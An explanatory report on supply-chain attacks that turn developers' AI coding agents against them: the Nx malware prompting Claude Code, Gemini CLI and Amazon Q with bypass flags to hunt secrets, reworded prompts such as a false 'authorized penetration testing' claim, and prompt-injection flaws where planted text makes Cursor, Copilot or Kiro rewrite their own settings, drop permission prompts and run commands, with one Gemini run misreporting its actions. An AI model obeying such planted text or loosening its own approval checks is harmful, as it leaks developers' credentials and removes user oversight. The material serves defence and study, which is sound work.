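The bad versions of nx were therefore available on npm for four hours and twelve minutes, which Nx rounds to four hours. Kurmi gives about five hours and twenty minutes, but that matches the time until an Nx owner revoked the compromised account's access at 03:52. The shorter figure is the relevant one for someone installing nx, because nobody could download the bad versions from npm after 02:44. Two less prominent packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed available for almost twelve hours, until npm removed them at 10:20.

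Some victims had never chosen to install Nx in any project. Certain versions of Nx Console, up to 18.65.1, checked the latest version number of nx by installing it whenever the editor started. For anyone with one of these versions, opening VS Code during those four hours was enough to run the malware. Nx Console itself was genuine, unlike the Amazon Q extension, but it fetched a compromised package. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) found that many infections on developers' machines came through the extension, while others occurred in build pipelines.

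### What Nx changed

Strumpflohner said the team's critical mistake was allowing anyone who got into the Nx repository to publish to npm. The company audited its security regularly, required reviews of code changes, and made maintainers log in with two-factor authentication. But the npm token worked without a second factor, so whoever stole it could publish without passing any of these checks.

By 15:57 UTC on 27 August, less than eighteen hours after the first malicious release, Nx had moved all its packages to trusted publishing and stopped npm from accepting tokens for them. A person must now approve each release using a second factor. A team member must also approve pipeline runs for all outside contributors, not only new ones. Nx Console 18.66.0 removed the version check that had spread the malware, and Nx added provenance checks wherever its tools run the latest version of the package.

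Hsu (2026) reports in *Postmortem* that in May 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of the Nx Console extension using credentials stolen from one contributor's computer. The npm packages were unaffected. Nx had required a second person to approve releases of its main packages, but not of the extension. The attacker got in with the token that GitHub's command-line tool stores on a developer's machine. Nx had told its staff to protect this token with a password manager but did not check whether they did, and this contributor had not.

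### What the malware took

The tampered packages contained a post-install script named as if it collected usage statistics. It quit immediately on Windows, which helps explain why GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that 85% of infected systems were running macOS. On macOS and Linux, the script gathered the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys for other services. It ran GitHub's command-line tool to get the user's access token and copied the npm settings file, where npm stores its tokens. It also instructed any AI command-line agents it found to list other files worth taking.

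The script then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account, named "s1ngularity-repository" or a close variant, and uploaded the stolen data there. It had encoded the data two or three times, but in a standard format that anyone can decode. Finally, it changed the files that run when a terminal opens, so that each new terminal asked for the user's system password and shut the machine down if they entered it.

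Because the attacker published the stolen data on GitHub, they did not need a server that investigators might trace. Wiz also notes that webhook.site keeps only 100 records for an anonymous user, too few for this many victims. But anybody could read the data on GitHub. GitHub took the repositories offline at about 09:00 UTC on 27 August. Wiz estimates that they had been exposed for around eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to have downloaded them.

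The script could not upload its findings without a usable GitHub token, so an infected machine without one would leave no public trace. Wiz warns that an unknown number of other people may have run the malware without their data leaving the computer.

### Three phases of exposure

Wiz divides the harm into three phases.

| Phase | When, in 2025 | What became public | Wiz's count |
|---|---|---|---|
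| 1 | 26–27 August | Credentials and files from infected machines | Over 1,700 users |
| 2 | 28–29 August | Victims' private repositories, under new names | Over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts |
| 3 | From the evening of 31 August | One organisation's repositories, uploaded through two users' accounts | Over 500 repositories |

In the second phase, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to log in as the victims, rename their private repositories and make them public. Wiz concluded that a single script made these changes over about ten hours, connecting through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. About two-thirds of the affected accounts belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed. Kurmi adds that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into the accounts of compromised users, so making the originals private again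 did not necessarily hide the code.

Many companies did not know this was happening. The malware published employees' credentials under their own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs often did not cover. Nx left messages in the leaked repositories to warn their owners, but these often did not reach the companies' security staff. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, most said they had not known of their exposure.

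### How long the stolen tokens stayed valid

Taking down a repository removes the stolen credentials from public view but doesn't revoke them. Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens and found that almost 90% still worked on the morning of 28 August, a full day after GitHub had taken the repositories down. Almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% were still valid.

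The second phase ran from the afternoon of 28 August to the early hours of the 29th, while most of the tokens still worked. If GitHub had revoked them when it hid the repositories, the attacker could not have used them to expose private code. Revoking tokens in bulk can break legitimate automated jobs, which may be one reason for the delay, but GitHub could already identify the affected accounts from the repositories it was taking down.

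The npm tokens stayed valid longer. When Wiz wrote its analysis, after the third phase had begun, more than 40% of those leaked in the first phase, almost 100 tokens, still worked. Any of them might have let an attacker tamper with another project's packages.

### Why the published totals differ

On 27 August, GitGuardian, a company that searches GitHub for leaked secrets, counted 1,346 repositories whose names matched the malware's pattern. It found at least one secret in 1,079 of them, and 2,349 distinct secrets in all. About half of the secrets were still valid at the time.

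These figures are compatible with Wiz's count of 1,700 users. Each of those users had at least one repository, and some had several because the malware ran more than once, so a complete count of repositories should be higher than the number of users. GitGuardian's count is lower because it was taken early. Repositories kept appearing after GitHub's clean-up because copies of the malware already on people's computers could still run.

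The estimates of the number of secrets are closer. Wiz reported more than 2,000 unique, verified secrets, but did not say whether "verified" meant that they still worked. GitGuardian detected no secrets in a fifth of its repositories, which is odd because the malware needed a GitHub token to create them. One possible explanation is that the script created each repository before uploading the data, so a failed upload would have left it empty.

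The two companies disagree more about the second phase. GitGuardian counted 10,767 private repositories made public, while Wiz counted "over 6,700". Wiz published its lower total after 29 August, the date of GitGuardian's, so timing can't explain the gap. GitGuardian used GitHub's public event feed, which records each time a repository becomes public, and may have picked up repositories that Wiz missed. It is safest to treat Wiz's number as a minimum.

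On either count, the second phase exposed far more secrets than the first. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the newly public repositories, about 35 times as many as the malware had uploaded from people's machines. Of those secrets, 11,168 were still valid. Developers had written passwords and keys into code they expected to stay private, so one stolen GitHub token could expose credentials belonging to a whole team.

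### From one developer's token to a company's cloud

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used one of these infections to gain full control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the case. Google did not name the company and replaced the dates with the time since the infection. It calls the intruder UNC6426, a label for activity it has not linked to a known group, and refers separately to the Nx attackers as an unknown threat group.

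An employee opened a code editor that had Nx Console installed. The extension fetched the tampered package, and the malware uploaded the employee's GitHub token to a public repository named "s1ngularity-repository-1". According to Wiz, only the attacker's last two versions of nx, both released at 00:37 UTC on 27 August, used that repository name. The editor therefore probably downloaded the malware in the two hours before npm removed it, after a user had already reported the problem on GitHub.

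The script in the code that Kurmi published got the GitHub token from GitHub's command-line tool, without using an AI model. Google's summary, however, gives AI a prominent role in the theft of credentials.

Google Cloud reports the following sequence:

1. On the day of the infection, someone used the stolen token to access the company's GitHub repositories.
2. Two days later, UNC6426 explored them with a tool called Nord Stream, which extracts stored secrets by adding malicious jobs to a build pipeline. This revealed the credentials of a service account, an account that software uses instead of a person.
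3. On the third day after the infection, UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary credentials for the company's production environment on AWS.
4. Those credentials belonged to an AWS role that the pipeline used to set up cloud resources from templates. UNC6426 submitted a template that did nothing except create a new role with full administrator rights.

The third step worked because AWS trusted the company's GitHub pipeline the way npm trusts a project's pipeline under trusted publishing. UNC6426 could already act through the pipeline, so AWS issued it the short-lived credentials as if it were a legitimate job.

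With administrator rights, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, decrypted its application keys, and destroyed production servers and databases. Finally, it renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories in the "s1ngularity-repository" style and made them public. Somebody had done the same to hundreds of other accounts in the second phase, but Google does not say whether that was UNC6426. If the infection happened on 27 August, as the repository name suggests, the intruder was exploring the company's GitHub on about the 29th, when nearly four in five of the stolen tokens still worked.

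The company detected the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly removed the attacker's access, but too late to prevent the damage. Google mainly criticizes the pipeline's AWS role, which had permission to create administrators although deploying software did not require it. It says the attack would have been much slower or would have failed without that permission. It also recommends GitHub tokens that expire quickly and work only for specific repositories, which would have limited what the attacker could reach with the first stolen token.

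This is a single case, and nobody has published how many other victims suffered something similar. Of the cloud incidents Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, Google Cloud attributes 3% to compromised software packages and similar supply-chain attacks, and 21% to stolen credentials. The two categories are hard to separate, because a token stolen by a malicious package can be used much later by someone who had nothing to do with the package.

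## Malware that prompts the victim's own AI tools

The Nx malware stole most of its data with ordinary code, but it also ran a new kind of search. The script checked the machine for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q CLI, started each one it found with that tool's permission-bypass flag, and prompted it to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets.

A month before the Nx attack, the attacker behind the tampered Amazon Q extension tried something similar, but the command meant to start the agent was malformed. The Nx attacker's commands were correctly formed, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) called the attack probably one of the first documented cases of malware using command-line AI assistants to search a victim's machine.

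### What the assistants had to do

The agents only had to write the full path of every matching file to a text file, one per line. In the code that Snyk published, the script then opens that list, reads each file on it and adds the contents to the data it uploads to GitHub. In later versions, the attacker told the agents not to open most files or copy out their contents. This didn't prevent the theft, because the script opened and copied the files itself.

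The assistants ran under the victim's account and subscription, so the attacker didn't need their own model or API key. The data for upload also had a field for each agent's reply, which is probably how Wiz could tell from the leaked repositories which requests the models had refused.

### How the prompt changed in two hours

Wiz describes three versions of the prompt. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, examined eleven of the nineteen malicious releases for the security company Safety and found four versions. Four is the better count, because the version missing from Wiz's description is the one Snyk printed.

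The prompt in the first releases listed the folders to search, how deep to go and which file names to look for, most of them belonging to cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and password files. Less than an hour and a half later, the attacker dropped the wallets and the folder list. The new prompt told the model that it was an "authorized penetration testing agent" (a penetration test is an attack carried out with the system owner's permission) and asked for any interesting text files. After another 23 minutes, the attacker removed the claim of permission and called the model a "file-search agent". The last version, 20 minutes after that, asked mainly for configuration files, excluded source code and told the model to finish in a reasonable time.

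McCarty ran all four on a sandboxed Mac, with the bypass flags on, in Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

| First released (UTC) | What the attacker asked for | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:31 | Wallets, private keys and password files in named folders | Refused every time | Worked every time; 37,810 files |
| 26 August, 23:54 | Text files, as an authorised penetration tester | Worked every time; 181,071 files | Worked about half the time; about 408,000 files in one run |
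| 27 August, 00:17 | Text and configuration files, as a file-search agent | Worked in 2 runs of 10 | Never worked |
| 27 August, 00:37 | Configuration files, without source code | Worked about half the time; 89 files | Worked about half the time |

These results come from small numbers of runs on one machine, and McCarty's account is inconsistent about the last row, since the text suggests that Claude found 89 files whenever it ran. The large totals are also a poor measure of value, because the middle two prompts asked for README and licence files along with everything else. Most of those hundreds of thousands of files would have been worthless to a thief.

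McCarty concluded that the attacker was testing in public, with no real planning behind the successive releases. The last prompt supports this, because the attacker told the model that it was working in a Linux environment, although most of the infected systems ran macOS. On the Mac, Claude then skipped the Mac-only folders.

### Did the "penetration testing" claim backfire?

Wiz thinks the attacker's changes of wording mattered, citing the phrase "penetration testing", which was reflected in the models' refusals. A plausible reason is that the phrase marks the task as a kind of hacking and comes with a claim of permission that the model cannot check. Without that phrase and claim, a request to list text files is something a developer might well type.

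McCarty saw the opposite in Claude, which always refused the wallet hunt and always carried out the "penetration test". The two accounts may not conflict, because Wiz did not publish a refusal rate for each version, and its remark would be true even if only some refusals mentioned the phrase.

Wiz's finding that Claude refused almost a quarter of requests does not settle the matter either. The wallet prompt was in the newest version of nx for 82 of the 252 minutes before npm removed the packages, about a third of the time. If Claude refused only that prompt, its overall refusal rate could have been close to the one Wiz found. This estimate is rough because victims did not install at an even rate and some got the first prompt through other packages.

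Experience elsewhere suggests that such stories often help the attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an intruder linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a safety response. When the intruder then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag hacking contest, Gemini gave useful help. Google says it has since strengthened the model against this. Judging by the evidence from Nx, naming wallets and private keys probably did more to make Claude refuse than the tester's role did, but nobody has published the data that would show this.

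### From infected machines to stolen files

Wiz gathered leaked data from more than a thousand cases and traced where the AI search failed. Roughly half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants. Most of those had Claude Code, about 15% had Gemini CLI, and 5% had Amazon Q CLI.

Some of these tools could not run because their owners had run out of credit or had not logged in properly, or because their MCP settings were broken. On some machines, Claude Code rejected the bypass flag because the owner had not yet approved it. This may no longer be an obstacle, because non-interactive runs now skip the approval dialog.

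Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, showed a similar pattern. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because Gemini CLI is restricted by default to the folder it is working in.

Many of the remaining searches, with all three tools, covered only Nx's own folder. npm runs a post-install script from inside the package it belongs to, so an agent that searched where it started found Nx's folder. These runs all sent the attacker the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files. McCarty had expected victims infected through the Nx Console extension to lose credentials from whichever project they had open, but Wiz's data suggests that this often did not happen.

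About half of the victims had an AI assistant, and the AI search sent out data from fewer than a quarter of all victims. Wiz does not say whether it counted uploads of Nx's own files as successes, so the share of victims who lost anything important may be even lower.

Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in more than 20,000 files that the AI tools had selected. Most were keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic or for cloud platforms such as AWS and Azure. The attacker had first looked for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz had seen no successful theft of that kind.

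The AI search and the malware as a whole are best compared per case, because their samples differ. The 20,000 files came from 250 cases, while the more than 2,000 unique, verified secrets that the malware leaked came from a much larger group. The AI search yielded fewer than 0.4 secrets per case. The overall figure was between about 1.2, if the 2,000 secrets are spread over all 1,700 affected users, and 2, if they came from about a thousand. The ordinary code found at least three times as many per case, but it had an advantage, since every one of those users lost a GitHub token that a single command could fetch. It is also unclear how many of the AI-selected secrets were already in the environment variables that the script had copied.

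Some uploads may also have failed because the AI tools listed too many files. The 250 cases averaged about 80 files each, far below the totals McCarty got from the broader prompts. The script packed every listed file into a single upload, so a list of 181,071 files would probably have been too large to upload. That might explain some of the empty repositories that GitGuardian found.

### Refusals as an accidental defence

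A model can still refuse a request when a bypass flag is set, and in August 2025 the flag did not reliably remove Gemini CLI's folder limit either. Refusals and the folder limit stopped a good part of the malware's search, though both were designed for other purposes. Model providers train refusals mainly to stop people misusing the model, and here the malware's instruction arrived exactly as a request from the account's owner would.

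Neither barrier was reliable. Given the same prompt, Gemini stayed in its folder on one of McCarty's runs and searched the whole disk on the next. With the last prompt, it twice wrote its list outside the permitted folder and then reported that it had been unable to do so. McCarty concluded that the randomness of language models extends to their guardrails. The defender has to rely on the model refusing on every machine, and an attacker can easily try new wording, as this one did three times in two hours.

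Google Cloud advises companies to monitor their agents' behaviour rather than rely on the model. It recommends monitoring agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools and watching for unusual tasks, such as compiling lists of sensitive files.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Malware can also use a language model without relying on an assistant on the victim's machine. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one example, LameHug, on 17 July 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes LameHug to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and says it was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations.

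LameHug posed as an image-generation program. While the user typed in requests for pictures, it prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model hosted on the online platform Hugging Face, for one-line Windows commands. One command was to gather details about the computer and its network, and another was to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into a folder. The malware ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

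This design avoids most of the losses in Wiz's funnel, because the victim needs no assistant, subscription or settings. The model also has less reason to refuse, since it supplies a command and never touches the machine. But the malware has to carry keys to the service, and Google thinks those keys were probably stolen. Defenders can search for the keys, and the provider can cancel them.

PromptLock looked like a new kind of ransomware when it came to light on 27 August 2025, but it was part of an academic project. While running, it used a model to write small programs that searched a Windows or Linux system, copied data out and encrypted files. According to Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, it also had the model read the victim's files and write a personal ransom note. The model ran locally, so no provider could log its use or cut it off, and PromptLock's makers could have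 tuned the model not to refuse requests. Google lists PromptLock as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how such malware would fare against real victims.

### Why the attackers used a model at all

Wiz's second article argues that none of these attackers needed their malware to use AI. They could have had a model write the code on their own computers, tested it and shipped the result. That code would have behaved the same way on every machine, with no refusals and no record of requests at an AI company. The article suggests that they used AI in the malware mainly for the novelty.

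McCarty's tests support this for Nx. Gemini turned the first prompt into an ordinary file-search command, about what a programmer would have written from the same specification. The command failed at first because two of its options don't exist on a Mac. Gemini then rewrote it and completed the search. This ability to adapt is an advantage over a fixed script, but a small one when the attacker could have tested a script on both systems beforehand.

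Prompting the victim's AI tools may help malware evade detection because security software often recognises malware by its code, and a prompt in plain English does not resemble known malicious code. The AI tool's commands also differ from one run to the next. Wiz adds that analysts who run a suspect package in a test environment will not see the AI step unless an assistant is installed there.

This was probably not the Nx attacker's chief concern. The same script published the stolen data in public repositories and made new terminals try to shut the computer down. It also contained the full prompt and the names of the bypass flags, which are easy to search for. When Kurmi's company ran one of the releases under its monitoring tool, the tool flagged an ordinary part of the script, its contacts with GitHub during installation.

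Others see the attack as "living off the land", which means using trusted programs already on the victim's machine. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, takes this view, although it misdates the attack and wrongly blames phishing. It argues that the agent gave the attacker a search tool that could adapt to each environment. Companies also expect a developer's assistant to read files and run commands, so its activity may attract less notice. These potential advantages are a good reason to try the method, but in August 2025 the agents mostly returned Nx's own files or nothing. McCarty thinks relying on a prompt limited the attack.

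A model would be more useful to an attacker who cannot prepare the code in advance. Google found an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX. One variant asked Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour to evade antivirus software. The program was unfinished and could not yet break into any system, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

### Malware and local AI tools in 2026

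The method reappeared in February 2026, in a compromised editor extension for Trivy, a widely used security scanner. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* records that version 1.8.12, distributed through Open VSX, contained code that used local AI coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. Stephane Robert's blog, drawing on an analysis by Socket, dates that version to 27 February and a second malicious version, 1.8.13, to the following day. The extension started five agents, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot CLI and Kiro, in their most permissive modes. The company grith, which is developing a security product for coding agents, says in *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* that the attacker who got into Trivy was an autonomous AI agent.

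The Trivy attacker gave the agents a much larger job than the Nx attacker had. In the first prompt, which was about 2,000 words long, the attacker asked them to find credentials and other sensitive data and send them out through every available channel. In the second version, the attacker told them to write a report and use GitHub's command-line tool to push it to a repository with a set name. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) also describes the second release as a refinement of the first. The attacker seems to have learned, as the Nx attacker did, that stolen data is hard to retrieve when the request is open-ended.

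Malware that has the victim's AI tool carry out the whole theft contains less malicious code for a scanner to find. But its prompt also reveals the malicious purpose, which the attacker kept out of the Nx prompt, and the model has more steps to refuse or get wrong.

Nobody appears to have published success rates for the Trivy prompts, so there is no direct evidence that the method works better than it did in 2025. The likeliest improvement is that more victims have an assistant the malware can use. Only half of the Nx victims had one of the three assistants that malware looked for, whereas the Trivy extension looked for five, and many more developers now use coding agents. Agents have also become better at long tasks, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. The clearer reports of AI speeding up attacks concern tools that the attackers run themselves. *Google warns of AI-powered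 cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a cloud compromise in which intruders using an AI coding chatbot reached mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

Other malware changes the assistant's environment instead of making a single request. The SANDWORM_MODE worm spread through 19 npm packages whose names imitated genuine ones, according to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*. It first stole npm and GitHub tokens with ordinary code. Endor Labs reported that it also added a rogue MCP server to assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, and that the server then used prompt injection against the model. The attacker can therefore exploit the developer's later, legitimate sessions, and the malware doesn't need a bypass flag to start one.

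Google reported in September 2026 that a group it calls UNC6780 uses the credential stealer Dustmaker to plant or alter files in the hidden project folders of AI coding assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that the group collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

The Miasma worm connected one malicious program to seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026). The developer's tools run the commands in these files automatically when someone opens the project's folder or installs its dependencies, so a model has no chance to refuse.

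## Planted text that makes an AI editor run commands

In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the attacker's code was running on the victim's machine before an AI tool was involved. Other attacks start with only text, which the attacker leaves where a developer's assistant will read it, such as in a chat channel, web page or source file. The attacker relies on the model to follow the text as an instruction.

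In 2025, even after planted text had misled the model, a permission prompt would normally still let the developer refuse the command. The worst flaws bypassed the prompt, usually because the assistant could write files without asking, and some of those files controlled which programs the editor started or which actions needed approval.

### CurXecute: a chat message that starts a program

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the AI security company Aim Security, found the clearest example in Cursor and nicknamed it CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, demonstrates it with Slack, a workplace chat service:

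1. A developer connects Cursor to Slack through an MCP server, which is an ordinary thing to do.
2. The attacker posts a message containing instructions in a public Slack channel.
3. The developer asks Cursor to summarise their Slack messages, and Cursor fetches the attacker's message with the rest.
4. The message persuades the agent to "improve" the file in which Cursor lists its MCP servers. The agent suggests a new entry, and that entry contains a command of the attacker's choice.
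5. Cursor writes the suggested edit to disk at once and starts any new server on the list without asking. By the time the developer can accept or reject the edit, the command has already run.

Abu's command only created an empty file, but it ran with the developer's permissions, so a malicious one could have done anything the developer could. Slack is fairly hard to attack through, because an outsider needs an account in the company's workspace to post. Abu points out that the same attack works through any MCP server that brings in outside material, including issue trackers and customer-support inboxes, where strangers are expected to write.

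The official entry, CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a narrower flaw. Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing dotfile (a settings file whose name begins with a dot) but not before creating one, so the attack worked if the project had no MCP file yet. Abu wrote about the MCP file in the user's home folder, which applies to every project, and found that even an edit the user rejected took effect. The two accounts agree about the result, but a developer who read only the official entry might have thought that an existing file gave protection, which Abu's account suggests was wrong.

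Aim Labs reported the problem on 7 July 2025, Cursor merged a patch the next day, and Aim Labs published on 1 August. Sources disagree about which release was safe. Abu and SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* give version 1.3, while the CVE entry lists everything below 1.3.9 as vulnerable. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.2.1 and earlier as affected but names 1.3.9 as the fix. The cautious reading is that users needed 1.3.9.

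The severity scores differ too. The CVE entry gives 8.6 out of 10, whereas Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, give 8.5. The sources probably agree about the danger. CVSS, the scoring standard, calculates the score from ratings such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, and the ratings in the CVE entry itself produce 8.5.

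Nobody has reported a real attack that used CurXecute. Tenable says attackers did not exploit it before disclosure. The US agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", but it made that assessment on the day the entry came out, so the listing is little evidence of what happened afterwards.

According to Cursor's advisory, the danger arises when somebody combines the file-writing flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This division is reasonable because Cursor could fix the file-writing flaw, while nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely. But it means the vendor has to close every route from a fooled model to a command, and Cursor kept missing some. Researchers at Backslash found at least four ways round its list of commands that needed permission, and HiddenLayer showed that instructions in a comment in a project's README file could also get round it. Cursor fixed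 this in version 1.3, along with MCPoison, a flaw that attackers could exploit without fooling the model. The new protection for the MCP file also had a hole. According to Geordie's *Technical Advisory*, versions up to 1.6.23 compared file names with exact capitalisation, although many computers ignore capitalisation in file names. Until version 1.7 fixed the check, planted text could get the agent to change the protected file by capitalising its name differently.

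### Copilot turning off its own permission prompts

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found a shorter way to make GitHub Copilot run commands. According to the blog's *GitHub Copilot*, Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could create and change project files without approval, including a settings file with an option that approved all of the agent's actions automatically. The option was experimental, but every ordinary copy of VS Code had it.

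Planted text therefore only had to ask Copilot to add the option to the settings file, where it took effect immediately, and then run the attacker's command, which no longer needed permission. When Rehberger hid these instructions in a source file and asked Copilot about the file, the computer's calculator opened. The attack worked on Windows and macOS. Claude Code guards against this kind of attack by ignoring any project file that switches off permission checks.

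A developer might notice a comment full of instructions, so Rehberger also tried invisible characters. This sometimes worked, but models often refused, and VS Code usually warned about unusual characters. Rehberger also described a hypothetical scenario in which an infected machine could plant the same text in its owner's other projects, spreading the attack like a virus.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk found it independently. Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773 (severity score 7.8), on 12 August. CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with the fix in version 17.14.12, although Rehberger's demonstration used VS Code.

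The scorers rated similar circumstances differently, so the Copilot attack's lower score does not mean it is milder than CurXecute. In both demonstrations, the attacker plants text and the developer then asks the assistant an ordinary question. Microsoft rated the Copilot attack as local and requiring some user action, whereas the Cursor ratings describe a network attack that requires none.

According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), Microsoft said at release that nobody had exploited the flaw, that exploitation was "less likely", and that working attack code was unproven. Less than eight hours later, the CVE entry linked to Rehberger's write-up of a working attack. There are still no reports of criminals using it.

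Rehberger had warned Microsoft that the file with the approval setting was one of several that the agent should not be able to change. Changes to the others could start programs or add false MCP servers, and if a developer used several assistants on one project, one could loosen another's permissions. Marzouk confirmed the warning in November 2025 by announcing a way around the fix, in a post that Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces. Microsoft issued another fix under CVE-2025-64660.

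GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot Chat and found Claude Sonnet 4 the hardest model to trick, but he could still trick it reliably, The Stack reported. He concluded that users would have to keep watching what the model did.

### Amazon Q and Kiro

The Copilot write-up was part of Rehberger's "Month of AI Bugs", a series of posts in August 2025 about flaws in AI agents. Several of the posts were about Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, Amazon's AI editor. AWS responded on 7 October with *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which gives the conditions under which each attack could work.

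| Flaw | AWS's conditions for an attack | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q runs an attacker's commands | An open chat session, and deliberate access to a malicious file with a command such as `find` or `grep` | Language Server 1.22.0, 17 July 2025 |
| Amazon Q leaks data through name lookups | The developer accepts a suggestion, produced by planted text, that contains a command such as `ping` | Language Server 1.24.0, 29 July 2025 |
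| Kiro changes its own settings and runs code | Local access to the system, in order to inject the instructions | Kiro 0.1.42, 1 August 2025 |

Amazon Q ran `find`, `grep` and similar commands without confirmation because they normally just search or print text. But `find` can also start other programs, so an attacker could use it to run any command without confirmation. The name-lookup attack used `ping`, which also seems harmless. Before `ping` contacts a machine, the computer looks up the machine's name by sending a query to the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker runs that server and gets a stolen secret included in the name, they receive the secret with the query.

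AWS's conditions are fair for Amazon Q, since coding assistants routinely open and search strangers' files. Its condition for Kiro is harder to accept. AWS says that an attacker needs local access to inject the instructions, but Rehberger's title calls the attack an indirect prompt injection, which means the text can reach the agent without such access, for instance in a project the developer downloads. The fix was also partial, because Kiro now asks for confirmation in Supervised mode, but the flaw had existed in both that mode and Autopilot. Developers who chose Autopilot had agreed to fewer confirmation prompts, but they may not have realised that the agent could rewrite its own settings.

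AWS released the first of these fixes the same day it shipped the tampered Amazon Q extension, but the two problems were unrelated.

### IDEsaster

Marzouk spent about six months in 2025 looking for flaws of this type across the market and named the collection IDEsaster, after "integrated development environment" (IDE), the term for a full-featured code editor. According to The Hacker News (2025), it contains more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on "each and every AI IDE tested".

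The collection's argument is that companies adding an agent to an editor think about the agent's new tools but overlook the editor itself. Editors have long had features that start programs or fetch web addresses. These were reasonably safe while a person decided when to use them, but an agent that can write files can trigger them, and anyone who plants text for the agent to read can trigger them through it.

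One of Marzouk's chains steals data without running a command. An editor can check a data file's layout against a description called a schema, and if the file gives a web address for its schema, the editor fetches it automatically. Planted text gets the agent to read a secret and then write a data file whose schema address contains that secret. When the editor requests that address, the attacker can read the secret in their web server's log. Many assistants allowed both the read and the write without asking the user. Other chains change a setting that tells the editor where to find a helper program, so that the editor starts the attacker's program instead.

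This explains the pattern better than the idea that each vendor made a separate careless mistake. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are built on the same code as VS Code and inherit its features, while Zed and JetBrains' Junie are not but have comparable features. It also explains why the fixes for Cursor and Copilot needed further fixes, because a vendor that protects one settings file still has many others in the editor to protect. "Universal" here means that a chain works across products, not that it works every time, since each chain still depends on a model following planted text.

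### How often the attacks worked in 2025

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure that. The researchers wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 known attack techniques and put each one into a coding rule file. Rule files tell an assistant how to write code for a project, and developers often download other people's. The researchers then loaded an open-source project containing the poisoned file in Cursor or Copilot, asked the assistant to tidy up the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran over the next three minutes.

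They gave both editors permission to run every command without asking. On one TypeScript project, the results depended on the editor as well as the model:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, choosing the model automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
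| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

With Cursor's automatic setting, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. Results for the same model differed widely between editors, which suggests that the instructions and checks around a model matter about as much as the choice between these two models.

The study defined success generously, counting any attack in which the assistant ran at least one of the relevant commands, apart from routine set-up. Some of the 314 instructions were also mild, such as listing the machine's settings, and these "discovery" tasks succeeded 91% of the time. Sending data out succeeded 56% of the time, though only nine instructions tested it. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic scoring was almost always right and that about 90% of the successful attacks had run to completion. Counting only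 completed attacks, the highest success rate would be nearer 75%, which is still very high.

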